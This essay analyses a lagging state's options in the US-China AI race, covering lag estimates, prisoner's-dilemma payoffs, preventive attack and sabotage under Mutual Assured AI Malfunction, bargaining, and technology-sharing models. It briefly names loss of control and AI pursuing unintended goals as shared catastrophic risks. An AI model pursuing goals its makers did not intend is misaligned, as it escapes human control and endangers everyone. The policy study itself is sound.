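# Strategic options of a lagging state in a multi-actor AI race

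## What it means to be behind, and what a lagging state can do

An AI race is a competition between states, and between the firms inside them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The United States and China dominate it. Most frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, comes from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese developers are technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and TikTok's owner ByteDance) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. They are inventive but comparatively small and short of chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and most of them let anyone download their best models for free. Governments mostly influence the race from outside. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and AI has been central to Beijing's technology policy for more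 than a decade.

The United States and China both regard AI as critical to their economic and military strength, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reported before the two presidents met in September 2026. The larger gains would come from systems more advanced than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would greatly exceed them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists several ways AGI could shift power between the two countries, including faster economic growth, influence over what people around the world read and watch, and new military capabilities. It also lists a large-scale loss of control over the technology, which would benefit no one.

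President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). A more careful argument for why coming first matters is that AI systems help with AI research, so progress may accelerate as they improve. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project's forecasters in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. In Gan's calibration, the second half of that progress takes about three months, so a state six months behind would still be less than halfway when the leading state reached the endpoint.

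A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Many people doubt that AI could provide one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that AI development has no single threshold that confers omnipotence, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that AGI would not free a state from its vulnerability to a rival's nuclear weapons. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, makes the point that matters most for a lagging state's behaviour, which is that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so fear of a rival's decisive advantage can provoke an attack even if the advantage is illusory.

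Analysts also disagree about whether China is pursuing the same goal as its rivals. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China "very much sees it as a race". The analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers instead aim to spread useful AI through manufacturing, health care and government. On that view, a country can trail at the frontier and be fairly content with its position.

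### Lag and catch-up time

The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable AI systems, and a lagging state is one whose best systems are less capable. A lagging state's lag is the number of months since the leading state's best systems were as capable as its own are now. Its catch-up time is the number of months it would need to match the leading state if the leading state stopped advancing. Lag and catch-up time can differ by a factor of two or more.

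Suppose capability came in points. The leading state is 60 points ahead, and both states gain 10 points a month, so the lag is six months. Now the leading state halts. If the lagging state earned all 10 of its monthly points through its own research, it would close the gap in six months. But suppose it earns only 2 that way, and the other 8 come from diffusion, meaning ideas, data and model outputs that leak across from the leader. Diffusion depends on there being something left to copy. Let it close about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month, and the chase slows down as it goes:

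| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap (points) | Lagging state's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a state six months behind the leader takes 12 months to catch up. Gan uses the same two figures, which are judgments and not evidence about the real China. They imply that the lagging state draws about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. In Gan's model, a state that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

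American debates about slowing AI development tend to measure the lead by a rival's lag, when the relevant measure is how long the rival would take to catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Using the lag to measure that lead probably understates how much they can slow down.

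### How far behind China is

The standard measurement comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored just under 145, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached eight months earlier, at the end of March. The best American model at the time scored 154, about nine points higher. By Epoch AI's count the frontier has been rising 14 points a year, so that gap also equals about eight months of progress.

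*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a seven-month American lead, but that figure comes from Epoch, so it isn't independent evidence. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a newer Epoch estimate that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also reported an estimate that the gap could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

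All of these figures compare public release dates, which probably understates China's lag, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for this, which would put the true gap near nine months. The two-month figure is its author's personal estimate.

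By contrast, President Trump said in September 2026 that he "would say a year" when describing the American lead, according to ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*. He named no test, pair of models or starting date, so the remark is best read as an impression. His figure is also longer than the few months US officials usually give. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* collected outside estimates in January 2026 that ranged from six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six months, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese firm matches a new American model in six to 18. Trump's figure is within Sheehan's range and well above Epoch's average.

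One calculation does produce a gap of about a year, but it is for a China that could not draw on American work. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that China recovers about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. ChinaTalk suspects the true saving is a little larger, since a firm that trails by a few months can also buy older training data cheaply and adopt techniques that others have already proved. So China is perhaps seven to nine months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work. These savings are the real-world counterpart of the diffusion in the table above.

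Other sources report much smaller gaps. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent, close to the 2.7 percent that Stanford researchers reported in March 2026. These figures measure differences in score, and a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 was eight months behind the American frontier on Epoch's index, but the difference in score was only 6 percent. The Asia Society's estimate of two to three months does measure time, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch's.

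Better measurement might not settle much in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

China is the usual example of a lagging state, but the United States could also fall behind. CNAS advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when the United States might step in to stop China from developing it. Nearly every other country trails both powers. France has one of the stronger AI firms outside them, Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025. DeepSeek had scored 139 that January, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April.

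### The five options

A state in this position has five broad choices.

- It can bargain with the leading state, trading its own restraint or its power to cause trouble for limits that bind both sides. The summit of September 2026, at which Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, was a small move of this kind.
- It can strike at the leader's programme before the gap widens. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage short of open war. A preventive attack is open force used now because the rival will be stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers a blow that the attacker believes is imminent.
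- It can race to catch up, by spending more, copying more and getting hold of more chips.
- It can wait, letting the leader pay for the discoveries and run the first risks, while it makes its weapons, networks and economy harder to coerce.
- It can stop building frontier AI altogether, whatever the others do, because it judges the technology more dangerous than second place.

States can combine these options, most obviously by bargaining while they race. Any bargain also depends on each state's outside option, which is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. For two rivals building AI, that usually means the race continues.

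### Why both sides race

The simplest explanation for why the race continues is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. In Gan's version, a state gets C when both pause, T when it advances while the other pauses, R when both advance, and S when it pauses while the other advances, where T > C > R > S. In the table below, the leading state's payoff comes first in each pair.

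| | Lagging state pauses | Lagging state advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state pauses | C, C (2.5, 2.5) | S, T (0.6, 3.2) |
| Leading state advances | T, S (3.2, 0.6) | R, R (1.0, 1.0) |

If its rival pauses, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both states therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused. The 1.0 is each state's outside option in this game.

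Gan calculates the payoffs by valuing survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and giving each state half the control when both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so only the order of the payoffs should matter. Firms face much the same problem among themselves, and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has described the contest as a prisoner's dilemma both between laboratories and between states (reported in Kitson (2026), *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*).

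The table may not apply well to a lagging state, because it assumes that each side expects half the control if they race. A state that is well behind may expect less, and Gan's condition for the payoff order fails once the expected share drops below a third. At a quarter, racing is worth 0.4 to that state, while pausing as the leader advances is still worth 0.6, so it would do better to pause even without an agreement.

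## The case for sabotage or attack before it is too late

A state that has fallen well behind may do better to stop than to race, but that result comes from a game with only those two moves. A real lagging state can also damage the leading state's AI programme, secretly or openly, while it still has the strength to do so.

The best argument for sabotage or attack holds even between two cautious governments that know each other's strength and intentions perfectly and would both prefer peace.

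### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states sometimes fail to reach one. Sometimes they hide information from each other. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff rated the odds of beating Russia at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, and Japan could not have corrected them without risking its war plans. In other cases, known as commitment problems, both sides can see the settlement but cannot rely on each other to keep it, because no higher authority enforces agreements between states.

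In Fearon's simplest example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, since whoever trusts wrongly is dead. This problem leads to pre-emptive attacks because shooting first gives an advantage. Preventive attacks come from a slower version, in which one side is growing stronger. As it grows, it can demand more, so it will want to break any earlier promise to be generous.

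In an AI race, the leading state grows stronger relative to the lagging state. The lagging state's bargaining position therefore gets worse, even if its own AI is also improving.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how much the leading state can credibly promise. It can hand over everything at stake today, but for later periods it can promise only what it could not win by fighting, because it would take back anything more. If the lagging state can get more than this total by attacking now, it attacks, even though both governments know that a better outcome exists.

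To put numbers on this, suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of n periods, such as wealth, security or influence over other countries. An attack now would secure the lagging state a share p1 in every period. If it waits, the leading state will have pulled further ahead by the next period, and from then on the lagging state can hold only a smaller share, p2. Leave the costs of war aside for the moment. Attacking is worth n × p1. Peace is worth at most 1 today plus p2 in each of the n − 1 periods that follow. So an attack pays when

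n × p1 > 1 + (n − 1) × p2

Take p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.05.

| Periods (n) | Value of attacking now | Best peace the leading state can credibly offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.05 | Deal |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.15 | Attack |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.45 | Attack |

Over two periods, a large enough concession today compensates the lagging state for one period of weakness. Over ten periods, however, attacking is worth about twice as much to it as the best deal on offer. The 0.3 share it expects from attacking could also represent a 30 percent chance of winning everything, in which case it would attack despite a 70 percent chance of losing.

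If the leading state could make a binding promise to give the lagging state a share of 0.3 in all ten periods, the lagging state would gain nothing by attacking, and both would avoid the war. But both sides know that from the second period the leading state could push that share down to 0.05.

The answer changes a lot if war is destructive. In Powell's version, fighting destroys a fraction of the stakes, which makes an attack worth less and peace worth more, since the leading state would rather leave its rival a little extra than fight a war later. If war destroys 10 percent of the stakes, attacking over ten periods is worth 2.7 and the best peace about 2.3. If it destroys 20 percent, attacking is worth 2.4 and peace about 3.2. The break-even point is around 13 percent. In this example, once war destroys a fifth of the stakes, attacking is worth less than peace over any number of periods,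 and a nuclear exchange would destroy far more than a fifth.

So the preventive argument needs a cheap way to attack. Sabotage is the obvious candidate, but it usually only delays a rival. Suppose it holds the leading state back for two periods out of ten. The lagging state then gets 0.3 twice and 0.05 eight times, or 1.0 in total, which is less than the 1.45 it could get from the best deal. The delay would have to last four periods to beat that deal. (In practice no government would concede everything for even one period. If the leading state would concede only half, peace is worth 0.95 and the two-period delay comes out slightly ahead.)

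A delay is worth more if the lagging state uses it to catch up, but catching up can take longer than the original lag. In the worked example of catch-up time, a state six months behind needed the leader to make no progress for a full year.

### When AI would fit the pattern

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has applied this reasoning to AI. His *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes the commitment problems in AI competition as particularly severe. States that break treaties usually lose trade and allies. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that these pressures would no longer work on a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so it is hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance.

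Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI systems' governing rules that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. This is clever because the systems that give the United States its power would also enforce its promise. Delaney doubts that Washington would bind itself so tightly. Beijing would also need some way to check that the rule was really there.

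The lagging state might also be too pessimistic about what peace would bring. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state win any contest, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win with almost no losses or expense. A United States with only a decisive advantage might decide that crushing China wasn't worthwhile, because the effort would divert resources from its booming economy and sacrifice the gains from trade, and some Chinese nuclear weapons might survive.

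The most systematic study of when leaders would choose to attack is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the American research organisation RAND. Burdette and Demelash identify four factors that matter, each with a rough counterpart in the arithmetic above.

- The expected shift in power, meaning how large, fast and lasting it looks. This is the fall from p1 to p2 and the number of periods over which it counts.
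- How well an attack would work, which sets p1.
- What an attack would cost.
- Whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable, either as war or as extortionate demands once the rival is stronger. If the rival would in fact leave the weaker state alone, p2 is too gloomy.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the study in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). He reports that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give whoever builds it first a lasting lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders are more likely to feel they still have time to catch up. Clark adds that convincing a leader that AI is immensely powerful may also convince that leader to consider an attack, which is awkward for people who brief governments.

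RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes in its abstract that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Both conclusions count against a lagging state's argument for preventive attack. The risk of attack may be greater after one state has AGI and sees another about to get it.

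This fits the model. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and can use it in the attack, so it is more likely to succeed and its costs are probably lower. A lagging state that strikes early has to attack the stronger party over a technology that does not exist yet.

### Does racing invite an attack?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) used the preventive argument against Americans who want to race. That year a congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The case for the programme assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

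Katzke and Futerman accepted both assumptions and asked what China or Russia would then do. An American project that could disable their nuclear deterrent would threaten their survival, so they could rationally risk war to stop it. All-out nuclear retaliation would threaten their survival too, but Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. China or Russia might therefore judge that they could keep an attack limited, and prefer that gamble to permanent vulnerability.

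They accept that a state could race without this risk in three cases. Its adversaries might not realise what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the starting assumptions. It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its adversaries might think they can win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the leading state can't count on winning.

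The last exception closely resembles the present situation. China is perhaps seven to nine months behind and still competing, and it may not need to believe it can win. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to see the Americans reach AGI first because it expects China to put the technology to better use. He also suggests that Beijing might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. An attack could well be counterproductive for a state with that plan, because wrecking American laboratories would cut off the models that Chinese developers learn from.

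Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore applies, as they intend, only to people who expect AI to bring a sudden, decisive advantage. Someone who expects gradual progress can reject both racing and attacking.

They argue that, if one accepts the assumptions, the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. In Gan's game, advancing while the rival pauses is worth 3.2 and a joint pause is worth 2.5. If advancing alone provoked sabotage that reduced the racing state's payoff by more than 0.7, pausing would be the better reply to a rival that paused. Both states could still end up racing, since pausing alone is worse than racing together, but neither would have a reason to abandon a joint pause.

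In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), Philip Root of RAND first modelled the United States and China in a one-round prisoner's dilemma where each could choose sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its policy alone. Root then added "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition made competition fiercer and the situation less stable.

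The effect of repetition is surprising, because repeated play is the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. Fearon's gunslinger example suggests one reason this might fail here. If losing a round means losing the ability to punish, a player who cheats and wins has no retaliation to fear.

Root's last extension adds risks that build up over time and fall on everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These could create conditions for cooperation if they are large enough. Gan's game already includes a shared risk of catastrophe, and both states race anyway. Racing against a paused rival becomes worth less than 2.5 only when the risk from a single state racing rises from Gan's 20 percent to above 34 percent. The game then becomes a trust dilemma.

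Shared risk also gives each state a stronger reason to want the other to stop, and force is one way to stop it. The best-known argument for sabotage starts from these two points.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The idea is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

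*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that other states would not wait for a rival to finish building a superintelligence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. If the rival kept control, it might have power over everyone else, and the paper compares the possible gap to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as policy. They recommend that governments make this balance more stable and rely on it to prevent a reckless race, while also keeping AI capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive. You can accept the claim or the recommendation without the other. For example, someone might think that states are likely to sabotage each other and find the prospect appalling.

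Covert interference with AI development is near the bottom of the escalation ladder, followed by physical damage to the infrastructure that AI depends on. Delaney extends the ladder through conventional strikes on another country's territory to nuclear weapons, and thinks China becomes much less likely to act with each step up. Escalating gradually lets the attacker show with each act how seriously it takes the threat, and gives the two sides time to negotiate before the next one.

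Delaney also breaks the factual claim into three steps and assigns each a probability. He uses the United States as the leading state and China as the lagging one, but notes that Russia may have more reason to attack, since it has no other way to compete.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
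| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |

Delaney's estimates, multiplied together, give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down. These are one analyst's judgments, and a sceptic could shift any of them by 20 points, but they show how someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail. They are in some tension with the RAND study's finding that war is unlikely, though some of the difference is a matter of definition, because Delaney's estimates count successful covert sabotage, which need not amount to war.

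The last step is less of a capitulation than it sounds, because Washington would get something in return. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI. American voters care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China. But backing down under attack looks weak, and hawks in Washington might prevail.

### Can the threat work?

MAIM's critics object to it mostly on practical grounds. RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published an early response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their objections and proposed an alternative.

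A state that starts a war over a rival's AI progress has to know what that progress is. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it is hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify the decision. Public releases give an outdated picture because American companies hold back their strongest models. Delaney answers that China has capable spies and that American laboratories probably can't keep them out. I think he is right, but spies can only find out what a system can do, and the lagging state needs to know what the system will lead to, which even its builders may not know. Delaney concedes this. He adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will scale to superintelligence, so China could follow American progress closely and still be surprised by the result.

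**Unclear red lines.** Superintelligence probably won't arrive in a single event like a nuclear launch. The best candidate for a trigger is the point at which AI systems start to speed up their own improvement, but that is gradual too. A leading state could keep adding computing power in small steps and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague lines can still deter. NATO has never published exactly what a Russian drone must do before an ally shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that no ally would ever shoot one down. The escalation ladder also helps, since a minor act of sabotage shows the other side roughly where the line is.

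This reply depends on both sides reading the signals correctly, and the RAND critics expect that they won't. They predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity.

Mazarr and his co-authors say that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack isn't credible. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. Delaney thinks that advanced computing is still concentrated enough to be vulnerable. Dispersing and protecting it would take money and time, and a lagging state might catch up in the meantime.

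Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersal anyway, along with hardened sites and spare capacity, because a state has little reason to launch an attack that is sure to fail. Mazarr builds his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, around the same idea. Under it, the United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI, learn more about each other's programmes, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. RAND's *AGI Rideout* also favours resilience over holding back a rival's progress.

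Hardening makes an attack less likely once it is complete, but it might make one more tempting while the work is under way. A lagging state that believes the leader is about to become unbeatable already has a reason to attack before the leader's AI advances further. If it could attack successfully this year but not in three years, the unfinished bunkers give it another reason to act early.

Supporters and opponents of MAIM therefore disagree about how to build and protect data centres. In Delaney's account, supporters who want the threat to work would build them in remote places, where sabotage kills fewer people, and would stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see inside. Opponents who want the United States to race would harden them now and promise severe retaliation.

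An attack on American AI infrastructure would risk retaliation and nuclear escalation. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war, and strikes on American soil would break with that record. AI infrastructure is also part of the wider economy and military, so an attack meant as a narrow warning could look like the start of something larger. Delaney replies that the attacker would start small and that ideas about acceptable force can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. He also thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

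Mueller notes that retaliation is hardest to threaten against covert attacks, because the victim may not be able to show who was responsible. Covert sabotage is therefore the safest option for a lagging state, but it is also the most likely to cause only a short delay. The strikes that could stop a leading state for years could also start a nuclear war. This tradeoff seems to me the most serious problem with attacking early, and I haven't seen a convincing answer to it from MAIM's supporters.

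Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the central threat. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that the tension comes from building superintelligence, which would alarm rivals with or without a doctrine about sabotage.

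That is a good defence of the factual claim, provided that leaders do fear a rival's superintelligence. It supports the recommendation less well, since a doctrine could spread a fear that doesn't yet exist. Mazarr reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume that their country is ahead and will stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would not easily produce decisive battlefield victories, and that preventive war should be unlikely if policymakers agree.

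### If China pulls ahead

The United States could face the same decision from the other side. In his CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington rehearse that decision in an exercise. The recommendation doesn't mention military strikes, though it would be odd to study intervention without considering them. Studying an attack doesn't mean endorsing it, and an exercise might well persuade officials that attacking is a bad idea.

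Stokes's own analysis gives several reasons to doubt the case for attacking first. He divides the future into phases in which both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both do, and he warns that these phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable. American officials might therefore not know when they were in the phase where an attack was supposed to make sense. He recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of performance thresholds, which would help. Stokes also argues that building AGI first wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. The longer that takes, the more time the other state has to respond, and the weaker the case for attacking first.

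An attack on China's AI industry would also leave many of its models in circulation. Chinese companies give most of their best models away, so destroying the data centres that trained a model would not remove the copies already on other people's computers.

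## The case for bargaining from behind

A lagging state that could damage the leading state's AI programme may gain more by promising not to than by doing so. Bargaining takes far fewer resources than attacking and doesn't require winning anything by force, but the lagging state must have something the leading state wants enough to make concessions for.

### What a lagging state can sell

The most valuable thing a lagging state can offer is to stay out of the race. The leading state would then have no rival close behind, so it could take longer to test each system, and there would be one fewer project that could go wrong. The value of a promise not to sabotage depends on how serious the threat of sabotage is. Such a promise is also hard to verify, so the leading state could make concessions and still be sabotaged.

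Safety rules may be easier to trade, at least for China, since no one can recall its freely released models once people have downloaded them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. A Chinese rule that firms must test models before release, or keep the riskiest ones private, would address that complaint. Beijing would also be giving something up, because it is courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

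China's most immediate leverage comes from critical minerals rather than AI models. In a trade deal in late 2025, it agreed to lift its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments a year later were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. China had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026.

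Minerals suit this kind of bargaining because both sides can see whether the shipments arrive, and China can stop them again if Washington breaks its word. Using them is risky, though. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that new rare-earth controls would end the trade truce.

China can also offer access to its market, which American chipmakers want to supply, though that access is probably worth less than it was. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip Washington will license for China, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own.

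Finally, a lagging state can let inspectors in. A leading state that is thinking of slowing down needs to know what its rival is doing, so it has reason to make concessions in return for access. Granting access may also give away little, since inspectors from the more advanced country have less to learn than inspectors from the lagging state would if the roles were reversed.

### What it wants in return

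The United States could most obviously offer China technology, but China already gets a good deal of American knowledge through distillation without giving anything in return. An offer to share research is therefore worth less than it sounds, unless American companies get better at preventing copying. Chips are harder to copy, which helps explain why they have caused more friction than anything else in the AI relationship.

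A lagging state also wants assurance that the leading state won't use its advantage to coerce it. For China, that includes assurance about Taiwan, on which Xi pressed the United States in November 2026 to "keep doing the right thing". The commitment problem makes this assurance the hardest concession for a leading state to offer credibly.

A lagging state can also bargain for a say in the rules. In July 2026 Xi launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to rival American initiatives, according to Mint's *Trump's no 'guardrails' to Xi 'human control'*. The organisation improves China's outside option by giving it some influence over AI rules even if Washington refuses to share the job of setting them.

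### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leading state shares technology and the lagging state stops competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In the model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, and one starts ahead. The same things happen in every period.

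1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states.
3. A discovery that neither state had before may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows how many discoveries away it is.
4. If the race is still on, the state that is ahead can share some of its older discoveries.

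Every discovery yields a benefit in each later period. A state that alone has the discovery keeps the whole benefit, and if both states have it, they split the benefit. The state that reaches transformative AI gets a permanent benefit, and the other suffers a permanent loss.

Under the bargain, the lagging state stops doing research, and the leading state hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them never changes. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leading state keeps the final breakthrough for itself.

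One of Stafford and Trager's examples shows why each side might agree. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning the race is worth 1 a period and losing is worth -4. Both states discount future payoffs by 5 percent a period.

Even a lagging state too far behind to win gains from doing research. If it rediscovers something the leading state already knows, it gets half of 0.9 in every later period, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. A 40 percent chance of that is worth 3.4, while the state loses 1.25 by trying, including the expected damage to itself from accidents. It therefore won't drop out voluntarily. Under the bargain, it gets discoveries at nearly the same rate without that loss, and gives up only its chance of winning.

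The bargain is less attractive to the leading state, which loses the same 8.6 with each discovery it hands over because it now has to split a benefit it used to keep. In return, it avoids the lagging state's accidents and is certain to win, but that certainty is worth a lot only if it might otherwise have lost.

| Gap (discoveries) | Lagging state's chance of winning a race | Lagging state's choice | Leading state's choice |
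|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | Share |
| 2 | 24% | Accept the deal | Share |
| 3 | 17% | Accept the deal | Stop sharing |
| 10 | 1% | Accept the deal | Stop sharing |

The chances of winning follow from the settings above, and the states' choices come from Stafford and Trager's results. The two states reach a deal only when the gap is two. At a gap of one, the lagging state thinks its chance of winning is good enough to keep racing. At three or more, the leading state isn't worried enough to keep making concessions. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and with other settings a deal can happen at several gap sizes.

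Two changes to the settings would make a large lead safer. If ordinary discoveries were worth much less (below about 0.33 in this example), a distant lagging state would give up unprompted, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If accidents were harmful enough, the leading state would keep sharing however large its lead, to stop its rival from causing them. But if ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between the states.

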